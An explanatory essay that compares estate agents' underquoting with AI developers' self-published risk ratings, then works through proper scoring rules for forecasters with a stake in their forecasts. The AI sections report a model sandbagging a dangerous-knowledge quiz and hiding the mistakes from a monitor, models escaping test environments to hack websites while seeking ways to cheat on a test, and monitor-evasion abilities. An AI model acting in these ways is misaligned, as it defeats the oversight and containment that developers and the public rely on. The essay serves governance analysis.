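Underquoting was much larger in Dublin near the end of Ireland's housing boom. Ryan and Brannigan attended 210 auctions between September 2004 and February 2006 and analysed 87 at which the house sold on the day. They compared each guide with the average price of similar houses that had recently sold, and with a statistical prediction based on features such as size and location. On average, the guides were 33% below the price of similar houses and 24% below the prediction. All 87 guides were below the price of similar houses.

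The agents knew these guides were too low. Ryan and Brannigan also went to viewings of more than 700 properties and asked the agents what they expected each one to fetch. Every agent expected more than the guide, usually 20% to 30% more. The agents may have been talking up the property to a possible buyer, but Ryan and Brannigan had each recently sold a home at auction, and both of their own agents had recommended a guide well below the expected price.

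Houses with especially low guides did not attract more bidders, and they sold for less, with the price falling almost in proportion to the guide. Ryan and Brannigan concluded that bidders had anchored on the guide, and that underquoting may even have dampened the boom.

There is a simpler explanation for the lower prices. If every agent takes about 25% off an accurate private estimate, the best houses will have the highest guides and fetch the highest prices, even if bidders ignore the guides. The benchmarks allowed for size, location and general condition, but could miss other things the agents knew, such as a house's view. Ryan and Brannigan acknowledge that something they did not measure could have influenced both figures. Their findings are therefore better evidence that agents underquoted than that underquoting lowered prices.

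In 2011 Ireland replaced price guides with an "advised market value", the agent's estimate of what a knowledgeable and prudent buyer would pay. Agents who break the rule can lose the right to trade. Ryan and Brannigan suggest that such a rule might have pushed prices even higher during the boom, but their data end five years before the rule began.

### What happened when Swedish agents stopped

Sweden provides a better test of a remedy, because whole cities changed their pricing very quickly. Stockholm agents had said in a survey that they deliberately set list prices at least 30% below the sale price they expected, although this was illegal. After years of bad publicity, the largest trade association asked its members to advertise an "accepted price", which was the higher of the agent's own valuation and the seller's minimum. The scheme was voluntary, and sellers could still refuse an offer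 at the advertised price.

Firms with more than 80% of the market in central Stockholm joined on 1 August 2011. Outer Stockholm followed in January 2012 and Gothenburg in December 2012. Österling (2016), in *Underpricing Regimes in Housing Markets*, used these dates to compare areas that had switched with areas that had not.

List prices rose by about 15%. The association had announced the first change only five days before it took effect, which was too little time for agents to become better forecasters, so they must already have known that their list prices were too low. Österling (2020) later wrote that agents seemed to use these "teaser prices" on "rational grounds".

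Online views of each home then fell by 55%, visits to open houses by 24% and the number of bidders by 23%. Sale prices did not measurably change, and Österling could rule out a fall of more than 3% or a rise of more than 2%. The people who stopped coming had apparently not affected prices. Österling estimated that the extra searching under the old system cost about 0.4% of a home's value.

This seems to conflict with the Norwegian result that a lower asking price means a lower sale price. Perhaps buyers learn to add the difference back when all the agents in a city underquote by similar amounts. A Norwegian seller who asked for less than a published valuation stood out, and buyers may have wondered what was wrong with the home. Hidden defects may also account for part of the Norwegian estimate. Neither study found that low figures raise sale prices, which is the usual reason for using them.

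The Swedish reform reduced the average bias but made the list price only slightly more informative. The difference between list and sale prices became about 5% less variable. We would expect this if buyers were already correcting for most of the usual underpricing.

The reform's effect also faded, and underpricing began to return after between 18 and 28 months. The agents said prices were rising too fast to predict. Österling's explanation is that agents who underpriced ran little risk of losing their licence and gained more from the extra interest. The supervisory authority received reports about the list prices of 32 agents in 2014 and 105 in 2015, out of about 6,700 licensed agents in the country.

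### Victoria's rules and fines

Victoria, the Australian state that includes Melbourne, has used the law instead. Agents there must identify three comparable properties so that buyers can judge the advertised price. According to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *New changes to property sales and underquoting laws*, since October 2026 an agent who can find only one or two must list those and describe the key features of each. The agent still chooses the comparisons, so buyers face the same problem as the customers of Milgrom's salesman, who shows only the most favourable data.

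The regulator also has a taskforce that follows sales campaigns from the first advertisement to the auction. *Victorian reserve price switch-up sees underquoting inspectors out in full force* (Crotty, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the taskforce had monitored more than 3,330 campaigns, given more than 420 written warnings and dealt with 260 infringement notices worth over A$3m. That is about one notice for every 13 campaigns, at an average of about A$11,500 each. These totals cannot show how common underquoting is, because inspectors may pick the campaigns that look suspicious.

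*Buyers on underquoting alert over fresh Victorian sale data* (Crotty, 12 November 2026) reported that price guides across the state had largely failed to match sale prices, particularly at auctions, despite nine years of measures against underquoting. As with art estimates, a single miss proves little, but honest guides should be too low about as often as they are too high.

### Publishing the reserve

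*Reserve prices to go public in Victoria property shake-up* (Crotty, 2026) reports that the state government introduced a stronger law in June 2026. For auctions and fixed-date sales from 16 October, the agent must publish the seller's reserve at least seven days in advance. The reserve must be a single dollar figure, without words such as "from" or "over", and the agent must update all advertising to match. If the agent misses the deadline, the sale cannot go ahead.

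The first figures cover only the week ending around 18 October. *Melbourne auctions drop sharply as reserve disclosure rules start* (Martin, 2026) reports that Melbourne held 500 auctions that week, 28.9% fewer than the week before and less than half as many as a year earlier. The preliminary clearance rate, the share of auctioned homes that sold, was 56.2%, the highest in four weeks.

The law may have caused some of the fall in Melbourne auctions, since Martin's figures imply that auctions in the other capital cities fell by only about 12% that week. But some Melbourne sellers may have moved their auctions forward to avoid the new rule, which would have inflated the previous week's total and exaggerated the fall.

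The whole market was also weak. Auctions across all the capitals were down almost 46% from a year earlier, and four interest rate rises since February had cut a typical household's borrowing capacity by almost A$90,000. Martin (2026) reported in *REIV urges rethink as Vic auction reforms loom amid soft clearance rates* that clearance rates were between 40% and 55% in July, well before the law took effect.

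The higher clearance rate is also hard to interpret, because owners with unrealistic hopes may have cancelled their auctions. The remaining homes would then sell more often even if the law had not changed a single bid. The rate also depends on the data source. The data firm Cotality reported a clearance rate of 51.2% across the capitals that week, while the agency Ray White reported 40.1% for its own auctions nationwide. That gap is larger than the 2.4 percentage point change in Cotality's rate from the week before.

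Another part of the law should produce better evidence. Agents must now publish the sale price within about a week of a completed deal, on the same statement that carried the advertised price, and keep it public for at least 18 months. From December 2027 they must also send sale prices to the regulator. Researchers could then compare thousands of advertised prices with sale prices, and Melbourne with cities that did not change their rules.

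### A reserve is not a forecast

Buyers cannot infer from a published reserve what the agent expects the house to fetch. If a seller expects A$950,000 but would accept A$850,000 rather than keep the house, the honest reserve is A$850,000, and a buyer who reads it as a forecast will expect a price A$100,000 lower than the seller does. The seller could also publish a reserve of A$800,000 to attract more bidders, much as agents used to do with price guides.

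However, setting a low reserve is riskier for the seller than advertising a low guide. Suppose a seller will accept no less than A$850,000 and bidding stops at A$810,000. If they have only advertised a guide of A$800,000, they can refuse to sell, but if they are held to a reserve of A$800,000, they must sell for A$40,000 less than their minimum. This risk is greatest when there are few bidders. In a boom, competition will probably push the price well past the reserve, so a low reserve costs the seller little. Österling notes that underpricing is also most common in booms.

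Consumer Affairs Victoria defends the changes as a way to make prices more transparent and help tackle underquoting. A published reserve can do some of that even if it doesn't forecast the sale price. A buyer with A$800,000 who sees a reserve of A$850,000 can drop out a week before the auction, possibly before paying for an inspection. An expert quoted in *‘Victoria got it right’* (Williams, 2026) argued that the rule could bring better-quality competition to auctions. The Swedish results make this plausible, since the number of bidders there fell by about a quarter with no measurable effect on prices.

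Victoria's law gets a commitment from the seller, which is easier to enforce than an honest forecast because anyone at the auction can see whether the house sold once bidding reached the reserve. Since nobody can see what the agent privately expected, a rule meant to draw out an honest forecast would have to reward or punish the agent according to how close the guide came to the sale price. An AI developer could make a similar commitment by promising to withdraw a model that failed a particular safety test. Outsiders could check whether the developer kept the promise, but would still not know how dangerous it believed the model to be.

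Sellers can also avoid the commitment by negotiating privately without a fixed sale date, because they then don't have to publish a reserve. The Real Estate Institute of Victoria, which represents agents, warned in July that the law could push sellers towards less transparent kinds of sale. If the owners who most want to underquote switch to private sales, underquoting at auctions will fall even though nobody has become more honest. The duty to publish the final price is not limited to auctions, so researchers should eventually be able to tell whether underquoting has fallen overall or just moved to private sales.

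## What AI developers report about their own risks, and what they stand to gain

When an AI developer releases a powerful model, it usually publishes its own judgment of how dangerous the model is. Like an estate agent's price guide, this judgment comes from a company with something to sell. A *safety framework* states which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card* reports the results for a particular model. Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports covering all its current models, including some it uses only internally.

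METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023.

Governments had little information of their own. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report test results, accidents and near misses to governments and independent experts. Developers would see each other's safety information only if they contributed their own. The researchers hoped that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from neglecting safety to move faster. But compulsory reporting could also encourage companies to choose easier tests, since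 the company that reports the result usually decides what to measure.

### From a test score to a release

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI cannot safely test that directly, so it asks the model questions about laboratory work and compares the answers with those of experts.

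For three of the four tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. For the test of tacit knowledge, it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
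| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its plain scores and three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI used the second count, though it was less flattering, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. The company rated Astra High as a precaution.

The Critical threshold is for models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or do all the work without a human. OpenAI kept one of its three tests for this, retired the other two, and added three new ones. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, but OpenAI describes the thresholds for the new tests as preliminary and difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the test that it kept, which involves predicting how well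 variants of a virus shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600. Both Astra and its predecessor would have crossed a threshold of 0.5. An outsider would struggle to tell if a developer had chosen a threshold to get the result it wanted, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here.

In August, Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give some attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one.

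The blogger thezvi thought the new wording described the main danger reasonably well, but worried that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He now expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to take precautions if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. Some flexibility is useful, because a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to adopt a strict one. But it also makes a rating harder to interpret, just as a house price guide would be harder to interpret if the agent could redefine "price" during the campaign.

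OpenAI's rating for hacking ability relied more on demonstrations. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no further guidance. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke into the core of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

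The security firm Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's rating of Astra was therefore more alarming than Irregular's results alone would have supported.

A Critical rating describes what a model can do, and OpenAI may still release the model if the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can intervene through its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of the company, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

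An AI model may do badly on an evaluation on purpose, a source of error that art appraisals lack. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by Astra's predecessor. Astra was following instructions in these tests, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose without being told to.

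### Words instead of probabilities

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible". In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a newer model. On hacking, OpenAI wrote, "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold". None of these judgments includes a probability.

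OpenAI may have probabilities of harm that it does not publish. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second framework that it wrote to meet legal requirements, says the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from hacking, weapons and losing control of a model. But the company expresses the results "where appropriate and practicable" as risk tiers, which describe what a model can do.

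Anthropic's August report comes closer to a calculation. As thezvi explains, it breaks the risk from misalignment into parts and defines the risk of each as the chance that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Anthropic then argues for verbal grades, such as "low", instead of putting in numbers.

Verbal risk ratings such as "low" are hard to multiply because readers can take them to mean different probabilities. If one reader takes "low" to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 0.1%, their estimates differ by a factor of 50. If a calculation multiplies two "low" terms, their answers will differ by a factor of 2,500, even though both have read the report correctly.

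Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add together. Anthropic published an overall rating of "low" but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". But thezvi points out that the report rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so by the report's own ratings the overall rating could not be lower than "low".

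In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The risk from misalignment had been listed as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text. The mistake made the models look more dangerous, so it did not favor Anthropic. But readers could have found it only by comparing the two passages, because the models' behavior would not have shown which rating was right.

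### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1m per violation. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model of that size.

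New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank AEI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that both states' laws go further than California's. AEI argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

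In the European Union, a Code of Practice under the AI Act has applied since August 2025, and enforcement by the European Commission starts in August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. OpenAI says it will update a model's report under the code if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. An auction house has no duty to update its estimates, but it has less need to, because the sale soon establishes the actual price.

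SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in an interview, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Like Victoria's rule on reserve prices, the law enforces a commitment, but a developer that makes a vague promise commits to little. Regulators and watchdogs can more easily catch a developer breaking a precise promise, so the law may discourage precision.

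### Why a developer might want a low rating, or a high one

Low risk ratings save developers time and money. Because OpenAI thought Astra might warrant a Critical rating, it encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and monitored everything the model did with tools. It paused any internal work that did not meet the new standards. It also monitors outside customers' use of the model for signs of misalignment, at what OpenAI calls a "significant compute cost". The Next Web reports that OpenAI had already slowed Astra in August because of the hacking risk.

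Safeguards also annoy customers. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking. If Anthropic had judged the model less capable, it could have blocked fewer harmless requests.

A high risk rating can be good advertising. OpenAI's system card introduces Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the best at cybersecurity of any models it has released, and sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in customers' software. A bank that wants to check its own systems may see a warning about a model's hacking ability as a reason to buy it.

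Alarming reports can also help a company influence the law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. A month later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to Fortune (2026). Stricter rules could help a large developer if smaller rivals found them harder to meet. But a company sincerely worried by what its models had done might ask for the same thing, so we can infer little about OpenAI's motives from the request.

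If developers shade their risk reports, the direction probably depends on the danger. Some customers will pay for a model that can hack, but few would pay for one that might escape its developer's control. If what developers stand to gain influences their ratings, we would expect them to exaggerate the danger from hacking and play down the danger of losing control. This makes risk reports harder to correct than price guides. A Dublin buyer could assume that the guide was too low, but the reader of a risk report may not know which way to adjust.

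### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI has published a rating for hacking but none for loss of control. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts dangerous models into tiers, in May to comply with the law. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself, and Astra without giving a tier for any of them.

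OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Forlini describes the framework as a promise to give every model a tier from one to three in four areas: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But in the text, OpenAI set no numbered tiers for manipulation and called most of its approach to loss of control "exploratory". It also said that it would document its assessments in a model report and publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere. OpenAI may therefore have chosen tiers for Astra without publishing them, which may or may not satisfy the law.

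For two of the areas, hacking and weapons, readers can largely work out the missing tier because OpenAI seems to have published its substance under another name. The framework's description of Tier 3 for hacking is almost identical to the definition of Critical that OpenAI used for Astra, and Tier 2 for weapons closely matches the High rating.

The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. It does cover AI that can improve itself, and OpenAI judged Astra to be below High in that category, but self-improvement is only part of the danger. To reach Tier 2 for loss of control, a model must roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

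In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could hide deliberate mistakes from a monitor when told to, but it could not secretly solve hard maths problems while doing other work, because the monitor always detected it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute did not test whether it would succeed. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to say how it weighed these results.

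The dispute is therefore good evidence that a judgment is missing, but poor evidence that the company shaded its report. A company trying to hide the danger would have had little reason to publish the monitoring results, which are among the most worrying in the system card. The pattern fits the prediction that developers will be more willing to rate the risk of hacking than the risk of loss of control. But an innocent explanation is that it is much easier to check whether a model has broken into a browser than whether it would resist its developer.

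The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards. OpenAI said they were needed only if a model combined a high hacking risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified it. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a company that writes a rule, interprets it and applies it to its own product has many chances to favour itself, even unintentionally.

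### Risks the developer had not noticed

A developer can also publish a reassuring rating because it does not know what its models have done. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions during a test, and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it later reviewed its records.

A letter from US Rep. Casar's office, which draws on Anthropic's answers to earlier questions, dates the first incident to April 2026. Anthropic missed it for about three months and began to review the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

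Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in June, two months after the first incident. It already had the transcripts but did not yet know about the incident, so the rating was poorly informed, but the company could not have lowered it to conceal what had happened. A company's confidence depends on how hard it has looked for problems, which the company itself decides.

In August, Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating, saying that the risk its models posed in February had been "low", not "very low" as it reported at the time. The February report had overlooked the gap in the company's filters against biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, so nobody could review the traffic without going back to the raw transcripts.

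Anthropic had a model read everything people had typed during the period to find out whether anyone had misused the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from authorised attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic was right to raise the old rating even though it found no harm, because the risk had still been higher than it thought. The correction also went against the company's interest, since it came about three months before the stock market flotation. A company that had known about the gap and hidden it would have had little reason to draw attention to it later, though the correction doesn't show what Anthropic believed in February.

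The nearest thing to a comparison between a published report and the company's internal views is a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model described the section it reviewed as candid and largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for blacking out the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address them more fully.

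This is some evidence that the section had a reassuring slant and left out something important. It does not prove that Anthropic wrote it that way because of its stake, and the reviewer was an Anthropic product. METR, an outside evaluator, had similar doubts about the February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

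The model's review also mentioned that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. Shading assumes that the forecaster has a belief to depart from, and a divided company may not have a single one. If half of its experts believe a risk is "low" and half believe it is "very low", the company can publish either rating without anybody lying, though its interests may still influence which side wins the argument.

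### How risk reports differ from auction estimates

Researchers cannot yet check AI risk ratings against outcomes the way they check auction estimates against prices, and waiting may not help much. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first developer is right and about 99% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore only slightly favour the second estimate.

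Developers also have much more influence over the outcome than auction houses do. An auction house can advertise a painting and press the owner to accept a lower reserve, but it still needs somebody to bid. A developer that rates a model as dangerous can add safeguards or withhold it. If no disaster follows, the rating may have been wrong, or the company may have prevented the disaster by acting on it.

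A mistake also harms different people in each case. Most people who lose money on a bad auction estimate chose to take part in the sale. The dangers in OpenAI's framework include single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage, and many of the victims might never have used the company's products.

| | Auction estimates | AI risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Aubry and colleagues collected about 1.2 million paintings from eight years of sales | METR lists twelve developers with safety frameworks, and there are no catastrophes to compare with their ratings |
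| Time until the outcome is known | Known at the sale, except for what unsold lots were worth | Possibly decades, or never |
| Forecaster's control over the outcome | Limited: the house influences the reserve and the bidding, but buyers decide what to pay | Extensive: the developer chooses the safeguards, who gets access and whether to release the model |
| Who bears the error | Mainly the owner or the buyer, while the house loses its commission if the lot does not sell | Mainly the public if the rating is too low, and the developer and its customers if it is too high |

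## Scoring rules, and how a stake in the forecast defeats them

If the dangers of AI models came to light as quickly as auction results, a regulator could compare each outcome with the developer's forecast and fine the developer according to the size of the error. Statisticians worked out in the 1950s how to set such fines so that an honest forecast costs the least on average. This works when the forecaster cares only about the fine, but a forecaster with a stake in the report will still skew it. For rare disasters, the fine needed to prevent this can be larger than any company could pay.

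### Making honesty the cheapest report

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment or a fine. Some natural formulas encourage lying. Suppose a weather forecaster receives $1 for each percentage point of probability given to the outcome that occurs. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain then pays $70 if it rains and $30 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% earns $58 on average by reporting it, but $70 on average by exaggerating to 100%, which pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

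Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names two such rules as the best known. One is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports a probability r pays a fine of k(r − x)², where k is the largest possible fine.

The proof that this rule is proper takes a few lines. A forecaster who believes the probability is p, and reports r, expects to pay

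k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²].

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives

k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p).

The first term is the expected penalty for a dishonest report. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The second term is the expected penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome, and it does not depend on the report. The forecaster therefore minimizes the total expected penalty by reporting honestly.

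The other well-known rule is logarithmic. The forecaster pays −c ln(r) if the event happens and −c ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where c sets the scale of the fines. This rule is also proper, but it treats small probabilities very differently. A forecaster who reports zero for something that then happens owes an infinite fine.

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) gives a short proof that all proper rules for yes-or-no events have the same structure. Each rule corresponds to a curve that bends upwards, whose height at p is the average payoff from honestly reporting p. Choosing a report means choosing a straight line that touches the curve at that report. A liar's average payoff lies on a line that touches the curve somewhere else, so it is below the curve. The more sharply the curve bends, the more a lie reduces the average payoff.

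### Adding a stake

Now suppose that the forecaster also loses b for each unit of risk it reports, perhaps because customers leave. Its total expected cost is

k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p) + br.

Starting from the truth, a small reduction in the report costs almost nothing in fines, because the square of a small lie is tiny, while the saving is b per unit straight away. The forecaster therefore keeps lowering its report until the next step would add as much to the expected fine as it saves. That happens when 2k(p − r) = b, so the best report is

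r = p − b/(2k),

or zero if this is negative. Any stake at all produces some shading, unless the belief is already zero. A larger fine reduces it but never removes it.

Suppose a developer believes its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, and would lose $1bn for every percentage point of risk it reported, which is 0.1% of the value of a $1 trillion company. One unit of probability is 100 percentage points, so b is $100bn. To limit the shading to 0.1 percentage points, a regulator would need b/(2k) = 0.001, which makes k $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

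| Largest fine (k) | Developer's best report if it believes 2% | Fine if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0% | $1bn |
| $2.5 trillion | 0% | $2.5 trillion |
| $5 trillion | 1.0% | $4.9 trillion |
| $25 trillion | 1.8% | $24.1 trillion |
| $50 trillion | 1.9% | $48.1 trillion |

If the maximum fine is $2.5 trillion or less, the developer does best by reporting no risk. If it is $50 trillion, a developer that honestly reported a 2% risk would owe $20bn even in a year when nothing went wrong. The regulator could refund a fixed amount every year without changing which report is best, because the refund would not depend on the report. But to leave an honest developer no worse off on average, the refund would have to be $980bn a year.

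The ratio of the maximum fine to the loss per reported point matters more than the size of either sum. Limiting shading to 0.1 point requires a ratio of 50,000 to 1. For a weather forecaster who lost $1 of business per point, a maximum fine of $50,000 would be enough. Scoring can therefore work well for forecasters with trivial stakes but fail for companies whose value depends on the forecast.

A reader who knew b and k could correct for the shading by adding b/(2k) to the report, much as Stockholm's buyers seem to have corrected for low list prices. This doesn't work once reports reach zero. With a maximum fine of $1 trillion, a developer in this example would report zero whether it believed the risk was 0.1% or 5%, so the reader could not tell which it believed.

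### Paying the forecaster to be indifferent

A regulator could try to cancel the stake instead of overwhelming it with a huge fine. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to do this when a decision-maker knows what the forecaster stands to gain. In the paper's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case the mayor will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

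Suppose the mayor goes indoors if the forecast is 30% or more, the kickback is $50, and the forecaster faces a quadratic fine with a maximum of $1,000. A forecaster who believes 25% can report 30%, which adds only $2.50 to the expected fine, and collect $50. Lying is profitable for any belief between about 8% and 30%. Forecasters who believe less than that tell the truth, because reporting 30% would add more than $50 to their expected fine. An AI developer whose rating triggers expensive safeguards at some threshold is in a similar position, and would understate the risk mainly when its honest estimate was just above the threshold.

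Boutilier's solution is to subtract from the score whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor charges the forecaster $50 every time the ceremony moves indoors, the charge cancels the kickback and leaves only the score. Boutilier proved that every proper rule for an interested forecaster is an ordinary proper score minus the forecaster's own gain.

For the developer in the earlier example, the regulator would have to pay $1bn for each percentage point of reported risk. Charging $1bn for each point by which the report fell short of a fixed figure would have the same effect on the report. Boutilier notes that paying a forecaster enough to take part willingly can cost more than the forecast is worth, especially if the two sides' interests conflict directly. A regulator that can compel a report avoids that expense, and an employer who asks staff for forecasts can too.

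The harder problem is finding out how large the stake is. If the mayor charges $50 but the kickback is $60, a forecaster who puts the probability anywhere from 20% to 30% will still lie. If the kickback is only $40, some forecasters who put the probability slightly above 30% will report a lower one. Boutilier showed that if the decision-maker knows each of the forecaster's possible gains to within some amount, the forecaster can gain at most twice that amount by misreporting. The mayor can also limit the damage by choosing a rule with the heaviest penalties for lies close to the threshold, because only lies that change the decision can harm the mayor.

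This bound is reassuring when the stakes are small. But suppose the developer will lose $1bn per reported point, and a regulator estimates the loss at $0.9bn and pays that much in compensation. The developer still loses $100m a point, and limiting its shading to 0.1 point still requires a maximum fine of $5 trillion. If the regulator pays too much, the developer will exaggerate the danger instead. A high rating for hacking ability may attract some customers and repel others, so the regulator might not even know whether to pay the developer or charge it.

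Armantier and Treich cite Karni and Safra's 1995 proof that a broad class of methods cannot recover an unbiased belief if the forecaster's stake is hidden from the experimenter. This holds even if the experimenter knows exactly how the forecaster values money and can run several experiments.

More recent work has extended the theory without removing this obstacle. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) gives AI governance as its main application and looks for rules that make honesty the best choice whatever the reporter believes. However, the reporters in its model are AI systems, and such a model need not include the commercial interests of a company that sells them.

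*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds an audit whose chance of catching a forecaster grows with the gap between the report and the true probability. If the chance grows with the square of the gap, a small lie again carries almost no expected fine, and the fines have to be as large as before. An audit that is good at catching small lies would be much more useful. If a one-point lie had a 50% chance of discovery and a half-point lie a 25% chance, a fine of slightly more than $2bn would be enough to stop our developer from shading its report at all.

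The audit needs a much smaller fine because it compares the report with what the developer believed, while a score compares it with what happened. The auditor would have to find evidence of that belief, for example in internal forecasts or messages, which may be difficult but does not require waiting for a catastrophe.

### Why small probabilities are cheap to misreport

If the event is rare, the quadratic rule does little to deter even a developer with a modest stake from understating the risk. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the developer reports 0.01%, a hundredth of the real figure. If k is the maximum fine, the lie raises the expected fine by (0.01 − 0.0001)²k, or about 0.0001k. With a maximum fine of $1bn, that is about $98,000. Reporting 49% instead of 50% would raise the expected fine by about the same amount, though that error would hardly affect anyone's decision.

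If the catastrophe happens, the honest developer pays 98% of the maximum fine and the dishonest one pays 99.98%. In the other 99 years in 100, the dishonest developer pays slightly less and looks like the better forecaster. At a stake of $1bn per percentage point, the lie would save the developer $990m, so the maximum fine would have to exceed $10 trillion for lying to lose money on average.

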